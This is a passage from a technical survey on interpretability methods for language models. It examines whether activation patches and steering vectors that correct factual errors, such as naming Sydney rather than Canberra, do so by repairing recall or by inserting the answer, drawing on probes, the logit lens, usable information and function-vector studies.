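Jang and colleagues also copied states at the country's name, which restored nothing at any layer they tested, so the subject was probably not the source of the failure. Together, these tests make a good case for mechanism repair, but for an unusual kind of error. The researchers knew the model had learned the facts, and they had produced the failure by training it on only one type of sentence. A model that names Sydney when given an ordinary statement-style prompt presumably has some other fault. The tests also stopped at layer 6 of 24, well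 before the layers where one would expect a patch to start copying answers.

### Same subject, different question

Several studies suggest that a subject's state can carry over to a new question. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2026) summarise two of them in *Cross-Prompt Reuse of Entity-Replacement Responses*. Wang and Xu (2025) found that swapping subject representations changed a model's answers much as replacing the name in the text would, even when the donor prompt asked about something else. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took features representing California from one prompt and inserted them into a prompt about Dallas, and the model answered "Sacramento". The output names the capital of the inserted subject, a result that a wrong-fact donor alone would leave ambiguous.

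Chen and colleagues measured how much of the effect of changing a subject carries over to a new question. In the Australian example, they would replace Canada with Australia in a question about currency and record how the model's internal states change. They would then add that change to the internal states halfway through the model as it processes "The capital of Canada is", and compare the result with that of writing "Australia" in the prompt instead.

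They score the result by the log-probability of one answer minus that of the other. For the capital question, this contrast is "Canberra" minus "dollar", and for the currency question it is "dollar" minus "Canberra". If δ₁ and δ₂ are the changes in these two contrasts, then

s = (δ₁ + δ₂) / 2

h = (δ₁ − δ₂) / 2

The selective part, s, measures how far each question moves towards its own answer, and the shared part, h, measures how far both move towards the same answer. If δ₁ is 3 and δ₂ is 1, then s is 2 and h is 1. If δ₁ is 2 and δ₂ is −2, then s is 0 and h is 2, so both questions have moved towards "Canberra", whether or not that is the correct answer.

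In the main tests on small models, changes recorded under another question reproduced a substantial part of the overall effect. They reduced the error by 45% in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 49% in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with predicting no change. But they mostly reproduced the shared part of the effect. In the same Llama test, the error in the selective part was 11.4% larger than when predicting no change. Tests of the selective part were more successful in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

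This complicates the prediction for the same-subject donor. If a state recorded under the currency question restores "Canberra", the model may have selected the capital from what the state contains about Australia, or the state may have made "Canberra" more likely for any question about Australia. Patching the same state into a question about Australia's national animal would help distinguish these explanations, since "Canberra" should not become more likely there if the model is selecting the right fact about Australia.

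The results concern relative probabilities, not the answers the models would give. In the original tests of the small models, the scored answers typically had a combined probability well below one in ten thousand.

### Same-answer controls and Quirke's transfer test

The questions in *Can you map it to English?* are multiple-choice, so an English state may contain the chosen option. The paper's same-answer control patches in a state from an unrelated English question with the same correct option. If this also corrects the failing run, the paper treats the original patch as inconclusive for that item. That is the right conclusion, because the control shows that the original patch could have worked by inserting the answer, but doesn't prove that it did.

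Quirke used several matched controls to test whether an attention head holds a computation that researchers can move to another prompt. The experiments covered arithmetic, comparisons, digit properties, dates and clock times in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. For each type of problem, Quirke found heads whose removal hurt performance, then tested whether restoring their states repaired the damage and whether those states could transfer an operation to a new prompt.

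In the clearest example, restoring the own clean state of the Qwen head for adding and subtracting times repaired most of the damage within a prompt. Restoring it only at the answer's tokens repaired 0.06 of the damage, so the repair depended on the prompt's tokens. By itself, this looks like good evidence that the head helps to process the question.

But copying that state from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the donor's answer less than a control that kept the operation the same. The patch also raised other candidate answers, including impossible ones, so it was not transferring addition specifically.

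The same-answer control keeps the answer and changes the operation, for example by pairing an addition problem and a multiplication problem that both equal 9. In a separate test of comparisons such as "largest" and "smallest", Quirke patched part of a Qwen head's state, which slightly raised the score of the donor's answer. Same-answer donors could produce changes of similar size, and the patch did not change the model's choice even when the decision was close.

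Another Qwen head looks more like a source of answer insertion, because it seems to support the answer itself rather than the calculation that leads to it. Restoring its state at the answer's tokens repaired all the damage to arithmetic, while restoring it at the prompt's tokens repaired only 2%. When Quirke patched a group of heads between prompts, leaving this one out removed almost the entire effect.

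Negative results like these need positive controls to show that the method can detect a transferable state when one exists. Quirke added a known task vector to a Qwen prompt that did not specify the task, which raised the success rate from 0.267 to 0.800. The same vector had no effect when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke also trained three small transformers on addition and subtraction. In one, adding a vector replaced the requested operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two did not form a suitable state, so Quirke could not use them to test the method.

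Neither positive control matches the main experiment, in which an attention head's state has to override an explicit instruction in a large model. Also, only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type had the complete set of transfer controls. Quirke therefore does not conclude that these models lack transferable operations. The experiments don't test factual recall, because Quirke used factual questions only as a comparison when selecting heads. They are relevant to factual errors because they show that a patch can repair most of the damage within a prompt without carrying the specific content that a researcher might attribute to it.

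### Replacing the text instead of the state

Researchers can run a similar comparison without access to a model's internal states. Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers in which one of three models stated a wrong fact and then built further claims on it. They replaced the wrong fact with the correct one and let the model continue from there. As a control, they replaced it with a different wrong fact. They also asked each question again with no earlier answer in the prompt.

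Inserting the correct fact reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%, but inserting the other wrong fact worked about as well. Among the 97 cases in which the model did not refuse to continue, 45.4% of answers had a later error after the correct fact and 39.2% after the wrong one, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The correction doesn't seem to have worked by letting the models use knowledge they already had, since they gave the right answer to only 2 of the 111 questions when asked separately.

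The comparison with patching is only partial. Sadi and colleagues wrote the replacement into the visible text and counted errors in what followed, so they did not test whether the model could recover the original fact. Their questions were about obscure facts that the models mostly had not learned. They suggest repeating the experiment with questions that each model can answer correctly in isolation, which would be closer to the case of a model that outputs "Sydney" in one prompt but can output "Canberra" in another.

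## How much of the answer the patched state contains

As an alternative to swapping donors, researchers can measure how much of the answer the donor state contains. Even if the answer is readable, it may not have caused the recovery, because the same state usually holds the subject, the question and other content that could have helped. A readable answer doesn't guarantee a correct output either, as Lu and colleagues found in their multilingual tests. The state may also contain the answer in a form that the chosen tool can't detect.

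### The logit lens

For an intermediate state h, the logit lens calculates:

scores = W · norm(h)

Here norm is the rescaling the model applies just before its output, and W is the output matrix, with one row for each token. Researchers usually report the rank of the correct token, or how often it appears among the top ten. To judge a patch, they should compare the donor with the failing state. If "Canberra" ranks third in the donor and fifth in the failing state, the donor adds little that the lens can detect.

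The logit lens requires no training, so it cannot learn the facts itself. But it is reliable only if the intermediate layer uses the same format as the final one. For example, a model's output layer might turn the state (3, 0) into "Canberra" and (0, 3) into "Sydney", while its second-to-last layer swaps the two numbers. Before the swap, the state (0, 3) will lead to "Canberra", but the logit lens shows "Sydney".

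How well the lens works also depends on what the vector represents. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) applied it to steering vectors derived from fine-tuned models. For a vector that made a model behave more safely, many of the top tokens were words about caution, in several languages. Vectors for the paper's other tasks did not produce interpretable tokens.

A tuned lens is meant to correct the format by fitting a translation from each layer to the last. If the translation can only rescale and shift each number separately, it can't undo a swap like the one above. A more flexible translation could, but it might also do some of the later layers' processing, and so make an answer seem present before the model has retrieved it.

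### Probes and control tasks

Researchers train a probe on labelled examples, so it can find an answer in a format that the logit lens misses. But the probe may also learn the facts from those examples. If a state identifies France but does not contain its capital, a probe trained on France can still learn to output "Paris".

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this risk. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the internal states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45, and kept that label wherever the word appeared. To succeed, a probe has to recognise the word and memorise its label. They then calculated:

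selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on the real task, but the large MLP can memorise random labels nearly as well, so its accuracy is weaker evidence of what ELMo's states contain. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training and is commonly used to discourage memorisation, didn't reliably prevent it.

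Comparing layers by accuracy can also be misleading. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may simply make words easier to identify.

For factual recall, a control task could pair each country with a random capital. Researchers can also test the probe on subjects left out of its training data. This second test works well when many subjects share an answer, as with continents or sports, but badly for capitals, because leaving out a country usually removes its capital too, and a standard probe has little chance of predicting a label that wasn't in its training data.

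*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that control tasks are unnaturally simple because they give each word one random label, so the best model just memorises the labels. In real language, "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same label. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a prompt-based probe that reached 74.48% on a control task, only 19.80 points below its score on the real task. This made it look like the least selective probe, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on random labels reflects only the probe. A state that makes each word easy to identify also makes the random labels easier to learn.

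Probes can also predict whether a patch will work, which is different from detecting whether the donor contains the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to distinguish reasoning states that restored the correct answer when patched from states that did not. Across 25 tasks, the average score for Llama 3.1 8B was 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained on one task usually scored above chance on the others too. It could hardly have learned the other tasks' answers, so it must partly have detected something more general, perhaps how close the reasoning was to a conclusion.

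### Usable information

Usable information measures, in bits, how much a donor adds to what the failing run already had, which probe accuracy does not directly show. It also makes explicit what kind of model is trying to extract the answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) introduced the measure in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*.

In classical information theory, a state that identifies France already contains all the information about its capital, because the country determines the capital. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which classically contains as much information as the decrypted text but is useless to someone who cannot decrypt it. They therefore measure information by how well a limited class of predictors, such as linear classifiers, could predict the answer from the state. This measure is suitable for studying recall because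 looking up a capital adds no classical information to a state that already identifies the country, but it can make the capital available to a simple predictor.

If Y is the correct answer, the two main quantities are:

H(Y | state) = lowest average of −log₂ p(correct answer), over all predictors in the class

I(state → Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | state)

H is the uncertainty that remains, and H(Y) is the uncertainty when the predictor sees no state. I is the usable information. One bit is enough to choose between two equally likely answers.

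Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, extended the definition to measure what one state adds to another. For a patch, the added information would be:

I(donor → Y | failing) = H(Y | failing) − H(Y | failing, donor)

Researchers would estimate how much information about the answer the donor state adds to the failing state by training two probes to predict the answer, one on the failing states alone and one on the failing and donor states together. They would then measure each probe's average uncertainty on facts left out of training and subtract the second probe's from the first's.

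For example, suppose questions ask equally often for the capital and the largest city of Australia, Canada, Turkey and Brazil. The eight answers are equally likely, so a predictor without access to any state has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty. Suppose a linear predictor can identify the country from the failing state, but not which kind of city the question asks for. It gives each of the two possible cities a probability of one half, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty.

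Donor A contains the finished answer. Donor B contains only whether the question asks for a capital or a largest city.

| States the predictor sees | Probability of the correct city | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/8 | 3 bits | 0 bits |
| Failing state | 1/2 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| Donor A | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
| Donor B | 1/4 | 2 bits | 1 bit |
| Failing state and donor A | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits |
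| Failing state and donor B | 1 | 0 bits | 3 bits |

Each donor adds 1 bit to the failing state. Subtracting the failing state's total from each donor's total would give 1 bit for donor A but −1 for donor B, even though donor B supplies exactly what the failing state lacks. Hewitt and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in ELMo, whose second layer added 0.16 bits about parts of speech to the initial word vectors when measured by subtraction and 0.20 bits when measured with both inputs together.

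The added information alone can't distinguish answer insertion from mechanism repair, because both donors add the same amount. The donors' own totals differ, at 3 bits and 1 bit, so both numbers are worth reporting. The calculation also assumes that the failing run keeps its information about the country. A patch overwrites the failing state at one position, so donor B works only if the country is still available somewhere else.

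These figures are averages, but a diagnosis often concerns a single error. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a version of the measure for individual cases, whose value can be negative. If access to the donor lowers the predicted probability of "Canberra" from 1/8 to 1/16, the donor contributes −1 bit for that question.

How much information about the answer a researcher finds in the patched state depends on which predictors they allow. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) notes that a state can contain a lot of information about an answer in a highly nonlinear form that a restricted predictor can barely use. So even if linear predictors score zero, the model's later layers, which are nonlinear, may still be able to extract the answer.

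### Removing the answer from the donor

The logit lens, probes and usable information all measure what someone could extract from a state. They do not show what the model used. For that, researchers can remove the answer from the donor and repeat the patch. If d is the donor state and u is a vector of length 1 pointing in the direction of the answer, then:

donor with the answer's direction removed = d − (d · u)u

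If the original donor restores "Canberra" and the edited one doesn't, the removed component was probably important. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) uses a related test for steering vectors that make a model choose one software tool over another. It splits each vector into a part along the output layer's direction for the first token of the tool's name and a remainder perpendicular to that direction. It tests both parts at their original length and again scaled to the whole vector's length, since a part might fail only because it is too short.

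A state can contain the same information in several directions. Jiang illustrates this with a state that stores a value y twice, as (y, y). If a probe reads the first number, setting that number to zero leaves (0, y). The original probe then fails, but a new one can read y from the second number.

In small models trained to track bracket depth or whether a count is odd or even, Jiang found that the answer could still be read after deleting the direction a probe had used. A new probe trained on the remaining state of a transformer tracking brackets scored 1.000, the same as the original. In a Mamba model tracking odd and even counts, the score went from 0.987 to 0.988. However, the deletion reduced the bracket model's accuracy on the task by almost a third. If a patch fails after such a deletion, the reason could therefore be that the researcher disrupted the format the model uses, while the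 answer is still present in another direction.

The opposite mistake is also possible. In Jiang's pretrained Mamba model, a late patch closed nearly the whole gap, yet deleting the direction a probe had found could make almost no difference. Someone who tested a donor this way might conclude that the patch worked without the answer, when the answer was still in the donor.

Jiang therefore used a more thorough method called iterative nullspace projection. It deletes one probe's direction, trains another probe on the remainder, deletes that probe's direction too, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or the number of deletions reaches a limit. On the odd-even task and a permutation-tracking task, deleting a single direction had reduced the models' accuracy by at most 4.9%. Deleting the whole set removed 78% to 98% of their above-chance accuracy in nine out of ten cases, while deleting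 the same number of random directions removed less than 4%.

The method had to delete an average of between 66 and 100 of the 128 dimensions in these small models. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 runs reached chance after 256 deletions. Jiang's tasks also had at most 11 possible labels, whereas a factual question might have hundreds of possible answers. Deleting so many dimensions from a donor could easily remove its information about the subject or question as well, and then even a patch that works by repairing the mechanism would fail. To guard against this, researchers could check that a probe can still identify the subject in the edited donor, and compare the edited donor's effect with that of a donor missing the same number of random directions.

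Even removing all linearly decodable information does not always stop a model from solving a task. In one run, a Mamba model still solved the odd-even task after Jiang had deleted 23 directions and a new probe performed no better than chance. The model may have used information encoded nonlinearly, which a linear probe cannot detect.

### Freezing the later layers

Another causal test leaves the donor intact but freezes every layer after the patch, including attention, so that each adds exactly what it added in the failing run. This extends Meng and colleagues' experiment with frozen MLPs. If the model still gives the correct answer, the frozen layers did not have to compute it from the donor.

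Suppose the researcher patches the last position and freezes everything after it. If d is the donor state, f is the failing state it replaces, and c is everything the later layers added in the failing run, then:

final state = d + c = (f + c) + (d − f)

The final state of the failing run was f + c, so the patch can change the output only through the difference d − f. If an ordinary patch raises the lead of "Canberra" over "Sydney" from −1 to 4, and the same patch with frozen layers raises it to 3, four fifths of the gain needed no further computation. If the patch with frozen layers raises it only to −0.5, most of the gain depended on the later layers.

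A large effect under freezing is good evidence that the donor already favours the correct answer. A small effect is harder to interpret, because freezing also stops the later layers from converting an answer into the output format. In the earlier swapped-numbers example, freezing the layer that performs the swap would make a donor containing "Canberra" produce "Sydney". The stored values may also favour the wrong answer, as in Meng and colleagues' version.

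When researchers patch the subject's position, they can't freeze everything, because attention has to carry the donor's information to the end of the prompt. Geva and colleagues' results suggest that attention may also do part of the recall. Freezing different components separately can narrow down where the remaining computation happens.

Trying the same intervention at different depths is a rougher version of this test. An answer already in the output format should still work when inserted near the end of the model. If the intervention works only in earlier layers, it probably needs later processing, but that processing could be either retrieving the answer or converting it to the output format.

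### What function vectors contain

Function vectors make a good test case because their design limits how much they can reveal about any single answer. In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) gave models prompts that show a task through examples, such as several countries followed by their capitals, and then ask about another country. They looked for attention heads that carry information about the task from the examples to the final answer.

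"Function Vectors in Large Language Models" used activation patching to find the attention heads that carry information about the task. The researchers corrupted prompts by shuffling the answers so that the examples no longer demonstrated a consistent task. They then replaced the output of one attention head at a time with its average output on correct examples, and measured how much this raised the probability of the right answer. For GPT-J, they chose the ten heads with the largest effects and added their average outputs together. Each task has its own function vector, which is the same for every question in that task.

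Adding the vector about a third of the way through GPT-J raised average accuracy on six tasks from 5.5% to 57.5% on prompts that contained no examples. In Llama 2 70B, accuracy rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The vectors had much less effect when added in the late layers, which Todd and colleagues interpret as evidence that the vectors trigger further computation.

The same country-capital vector helps the model name Paris for France and Madrid for Spain, so it contains no usable information about which capital is correct for a particular question. Yet applying GPT-J's output layer to the vector gives "Moscow", "Bangkok", "Paris", "London" and "Madrid" as the top tokens. Someone who had used the vector to correct the model's answer about France could see "Paris" in that list and wrongly conclude that the vector had inserted the answer.

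*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) offers an explanation based on simplified linear models, in which a task vector contains a weighted mixture of the example inputs and a similar mixture of the example outputs. The output layer uses only the mixture of outputs, so it produces words of the right type.

Todd and colleagues then tested whether these words explain the vector's effect. They decoded each function vector into a probability distribution over tokens, then searched for a new vector that decoded to nearly the same distribution. One version matched only the 100 most likely tokens, and another matched all 50,000. They added each rebuilt vector to prompts without examples and measured GPT-J's accuracy.

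| Task | Some of the top decoded tokens | Original vector | Rebuilt from top 100 | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | lesser, counterpart, wrong | 48.2% | 4.8% | 39.6% |
| Capitalise | Vanilla, Copy, Adapter | 70.5% | 5.7% | 51.5% |
| Country to capital | Moscow, Bangkok, Paris | 83.2% | 58.1% | 29.0% |
| English to French | Mostly meaningless fragments | 44.7% | 4.8% | 42.0% |
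| Present to past tense | received, changed, killed | 19.7% | 4.4% | 6.8% |
| Singular to plural | cards, stocks, helmets | 47.0% | 23.3% | 27.4% |

The rebuilt vectors always did worse than the originals, and for four of the six tasks the top 100 tokens were almost useless. So the function vectors must contain something important that their most prominent words don't capture. Some of the loss may simply come from a difference in length. The output layer rescales a vector before decoding it, so two vectors of different lengths can decode to the same words but have different effects when added to the residual stream.

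Capitals are the exception. The top 100 tokens were enough for 58.1% accuracy, although this figure varied a lot between runs. A vector that points towards capitals in general may be enough for the model to select the right one from its own knowledge, in which case the vector supplies only the type of answer.

Function vectors can also carry the answer format of the prompts they came from. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) extracted vectors for producing antonyms from English, French and multiple-choice prompts. They added each vector to a prompt where Llama 3.1 70B had to respond to "salty". The English vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The French one mostly promoted the beginnings of French words, and the multiple-choice one raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vectors evidently contained some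 information about the output as well as the task.

Such findings are easier to interpret when compared with a vector whose contents are known. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) tested whether task vectors represent the task the model is facing or statistics about the input sequence. Because the two overlap, a decoder might recover both, so the paper compared each result with what decoders could recover from vectors optimised for the other purpose. It concluded that the model's vectors represented the likely task. Researchers could benchmark factual patches similarly by checking whether a decoder recovers more about the answer from the donor than from a state that only identifies the subject.

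### Vectors that work before the answer is readable

*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) makes the stronger claim that function vectors encode instructions for computing an answer, and that the model carries out these instructions in ways the logit lens can't detect. The study covers 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector is the difference between a model's average states on prompts with and without examples.

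The vectors often worked many layers before the answer was readable with the logit lens. Nadaf compared the best layer for adding the vector with the first layer where the correct token was in the logit lens's top ten for at least 10% of questions. The median gap was 12 layers and the largest was 26. In the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, the country-capital vector worked best around layer 5, while capitals first became readable at layer 30.

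In 10 of the 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked but the lens never reached the 10% threshold. In the most striking factual example, adding the country-capital vector at layer 4 of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced 88% accuracy with the best prompt template, but the correct capital was in the lens's top ten for at most 5.6% of questions at any layer.

However, the 88% comes from runs with the vector and the 5.6% from runs without it, so the comparison does not show what happens inside the model after steering. The unsteered model named only 8% of the capitals correctly, which gave little reason to expect the answers to be readable in its states.

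Nadaf also applied the lens after adding the vector, which is a better test. For the same model and task, the correct token was in the top ten in at most 7.8% of cases at any later layer. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's actual prediction for the next token, so if the correct token was rarely in the top ten there, hidden computation can't explain the low score. The likely cause is a difference in scoring. Nadaf counted steering as successful if the answer appeared anywhere within five generated tokens, while the lens test counted only the answer's first token at the first position. If the model wrote a quotation mark or a line break before "Paris", steering would be counted as successful, but the lens test would miss the answer.

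The pattern also had exceptions. In the instruction-tuned Mistral model, adding a vector for naming an object's colour raised the lens's success rate from 1.2% to 91.8%. In Nadaf's detailed results, steering sometimes did worse than the lens, although the paper states that it did at least as well on every task and model. For English-Spanish translation in the base Mistral model, the lens scored 100% and steering 92%.

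Nadaf used two further methods to check whether the answers were present in another form. The first, a tuned lens, left 13 of 14 apparent gaps in place, but it was a restricted version that can only rescale and shift each number separately.

The second was an MLP probe with a control task, in which Nadaf shuffled which answers went with which inputs. Nadaf counted an answer as readable if the probe ranked it in the top ten at least 10% of the time and beat the control by at least 5 percentage points. By this standard, the probe closed five of the ten gaps. In the clearest case, identifying the first letter of a word in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the lens scored 8.1%, the probe 91.2% and the control 34.6%. For capitals in the base Llama model, the probe scored 39.6% at layer 2 and the control 12.5%.

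Nadaf describes the other five cases as invisible to every decoder tested. Three of them involve naming an object's colour, a task with only about eight common answers. A probe can get a high top-ten score just by listing those colours, and the control did so too, scoring between 88% and 99% across the six models. Given the control's scores, Nadaf rightly does not claim that the probe found the answer. But the real probe can hardly beat a control this close to the maximum, so these results are not good evidence that the answer was absent.

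The probe also missed answers that were clearly there. For capitals in the base version of Gemma 2, the logit lens succeeded 93.3% of the time and the probe 0%. Nadaf tested the probe on countries that were not in its training data, so it had seen few of their capitals. This guards against memorisation but makes the probe a poor test for facts with unique answers. The probe's partial success in Llama could come from capitals that share a first token, such as "San" in San José and San Salvador.

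Nadaf is probably right that these vectors do not contain the answer to each question. The best evidence is that one vector works for many questions with different answers, and this evidence does not depend on the lens results. Supporting the stronger claim, that the model computes its answers in a form that the output layer cannot decode, would require a test that scores steering and readability in the same way on the same runs.

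*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) reaches almost the opposite conclusion about the logit lens. In its experiments, a score based on the lens predicted which concepts researchers could steer towards (correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 across five models) and which layer was best for steering (0.63 to 0.92). The paper argues that a steering vector succeeds only if the output layer maps it to a high score for the target token.

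The two studies may disagree because they use different kinds of vector. A function vector has to help produce a different word for each question, so it has no single target token. Steering towards a concept can work by promoting particular words. A vector built to restore one factual answer, such as "Canberra", is closer to a concept-steering vector. Finding "Canberra" in it would be a stronger sign of answer insertion than finding "Paris" in a vector for capitals in general.

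## Whether a steering vector holds the answer or helps the model find it

Suppose a steering vector makes a model answer "Canberra" instead of "Sydney". If a researcher fitted the vector to produce "Canberra" on that question, it may simply contain the answer. If the same vector also corrects the model on questions with different answers, it probably helps the model retrieve them. For example, a single function vector helps a model name the capitals of many countries.

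### How much one vector can carry

A fitted vector can hold far more than a one-word answer. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) looked for vectors that would make the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters and 12 layers, write a chosen sentence. For each sentence, they added a random vector to the model's internal states and adjusted the vector by gradient descent to make the sentence as probable as possible, keeping the model's weights fixed. They then gave the model only a start token and the vector, and generated text with greedy decoding.

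BLEU, a score from 0 to 100, measured how much the output and the target overlapped in short sequences of words. The sentences were up to 128 tokens long.

| Where they added the vector | When | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | Every step | 33.99 |
| Layer 6, after attention | Every step | 100.0 |
| Layer 6, after attention | First step only | 99.80 |
| Just before the output layer | Every step | 6.72 |

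The result in the last row is probably due to the length of the targets. A fixed vector added just before the output layer makes the same words more likely at every step, but a sentence needs different words at different steps. A one-word answer needs only one high logit, so a vector added at that point could still insert "Canberra".

Subramani and colleagues found that recovery was lower for sentences with shuffled words and lowest for random tokens, so the vectors must have relied partly on what the model had learned about language.

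Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, pushed this much further. They trained one vector per text and placed it before the text, where the model processed it like the embedding of an extra token. With this vector, Llama-3.1-8B could predict at least 99% of the tokens in passages of up to 1,568 tokens. For random words, which the model can't guess from context, the limit was 792 tokens. The model saw the correct preceding tokens at each step, so a mistake did not affect later predictions.

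On passages from books, the vector reduced the model's uncertainty by an average of about 4,866 bits. Choosing one token from Llama's vocabulary of 128,256 takes at most log₂ 128,256 ≈ 17 bits. Kuratov and colleagues used an input vector, which passes through every layer, so their figures don't apply directly to a vector added halfway through the model. Still, the capacity measured in either experiment is more than enough to encode the name of a city.

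When a steering vector is fitted on a question, restoring the correct answer to that same question is weak evidence that the vector repaired the failing mechanism. The fitting process optimizes for the correct answer, and a vector can easily store one.

A fitted vector may help the model find an answer without storing that answer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* describes vectors trained for Gemma 3 12B on questions about a city referred to by a codename, such as "City 12345". The questions covered only the distance and direction from this city to others, and the vector was active only at the codename. After training, the model could name the city and answer other factual questions about it. Training had never rewarded those other answers, so the vector probably supplied the city's identity and the model retrieved the rest.

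Inspecting such a vector may not reveal what it does, and the new questions were more informative. An obvious way to build one by hand is to subtract the model's state at the codename from its state at the real name, but the learned vectors pointed in very different directions from these hand-built ones. In a similar task with codenamed functions, repeated training runs also produced quite different vectors.

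### Testing on other facts

Researchers can use the same idea to test a vector meant to correct factual errors in general. They fit the vector on some facts, fix its strength and layer, and test it on facts with different answers.

Fitting a steering vector to several facts at once does not ensure that it helps the model find the answers, because one vector can hold several answers. Suppose a model names the wrong capital for Australia, Turkey and Brazil. A researcher fits a vector to the first two questions, and it corrects both by adding 3 to the logits of "Canberra" and "Ankara" on every prompt, which does not correct the answer for Brazil.

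| Question | Right answer's lead before | Lead after |
|---|---|---|
| Australia (Canberra or Sydney) | −2 | 1 |
| Turkey (Ankara or Istanbul) | −1 | 2 |
| Brazil (Brasília or Rio de Janeiro) | −2 | −2 |

The vector corrects both fitted questions but not the one about Brazil. If it had also corrected that one, insertion would be an unlikely explanation, because "Brasília" was not among the fitted answers. The test depends on that difference, so held-out facts are of little use for it if they share answers with the fitted ones, as facts about continents would.

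A vector could pass this test through a disturbance effect. It might just weaken a general preference for large, famous cities, and random vectors of the same length might do as well. A vector that repairs a failing mechanism could also fail the test, since the three errors could have different causes, and a shared vector can't help with a fact that the model never learned.

Lu and colleagues' translation vector comes close to being an example of repaired recall. The same vector was used for every question, and it helped the model give many different answers in the target language when it had already found them in English. However, the vector addressed a fault in translating the answers, not in recalling them.

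### A shared direction that corrected nothing

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, tested a shared steering vector on ordinary factual errors. They tested seven models, with 117 million to 7 billion parameters, on 500 questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Probes learned to distinguish the internal states that preceded right and wrong answers. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' average states, after a step that removed minor variation.

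They added this vector at the layer where the probe worked best, at the last position before the answer. They tried three strengths in each direction, making 42 combinations of model and strength, and none corrected any wrong answers.

Roy and colleagues' two possible explanations are that the direction accompanies errors without causing them, or that adding it at one layer and one position is the wrong way to use it. Their experiments can't distinguish between these. The direction also predicted errors fairly poorly. The probes' best scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.73, where 0.5 is chance, and in the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer predicted errors better than the probe did.

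A correction rate of zero for all seven models is surprising. Their reported accuracies imply about 2,400 wrong answers in total, and almost any effective disturbance should correct a few by luck. The rate also stayed at zero when the models sampled their answers, although drawing a new answer normally corrects some errors without steering. The paper does not report how often the vector changed an answer at all, and it has no positive control, such as a vector known to work in the same setup. The intervention may have been too weak to matter, or strong enough to spoil the answers.

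Many of the errors probably also couldn't be repaired. The smallest GPT-2 answered only 13.2% of the questions correctly, and it presumably never learned most of the other facts. A fairer test of repair would use only questions that the model can answer correctly when they are worded differently.

### Shared vectors that do help

*Steering When Necessary* (2025) reports a more positive result. It applies vectors built from TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, to two other datasets. One set of vectors came from Inference-Time Intervention, which shifts selected attention heads. The scores are for Llama-2-7B-Chat on MC2, the share of probability that a model gives to the true options in a multiple-choice question.

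| Dataset | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 49.54 | 56.50 |
| TriviaQA | 61.22 | 66.49 |

The vectors came from different questions, so they are unlikely to contain the answers. The paper concludes that they capture general features of truth. That is plausible, but the options already include the right answer, so the model only has to choose it. A vector could help a model recognise true answers without helping it recall them, which would be consistent with Roy and colleagues' failure to change generated answers on TriviaQA.

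*Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) counts steering on TriviaQA as successful only if the model replaces a wrong answer with the expected one. This stricter criterion is closer to what is needed to diagnose failed recall.

### When a vector follows the answer letter

When a model answers multiple-choice questions with a letter, a vector that seems to favour the right answer may just favour "C". Gao and colleagues tested this by building a vector with one assignment of letters to answers, then reassigning the letters without changing the vector.

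Their main dataset, NormBank, labels behaviour as taboo, normal or expected in a given context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is expected of a chef and taboo for an engineer. They used four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and always built the vector with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected.

A vector meant to move the model from "taboo" (A) to "expected" (C) could encode either the meanings or the letters. One test reassigns the letters so that A means expected, B means taboo and C means normal. The vector should then raise A relative to B if it encodes the meanings, or C relative to A if it encodes the original letters.

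The table gives the average shifts in log-likelihood after subtracting the effect of random vectors of the same length. It combines vectors for all three pairs of labels.

| Meaning of A / B / C in the test | Shift towards the original letter | Shift towards the intended meaning |
|---|---|---|
| taboo / normal / expected (original) | 4.63 | 4.63 |
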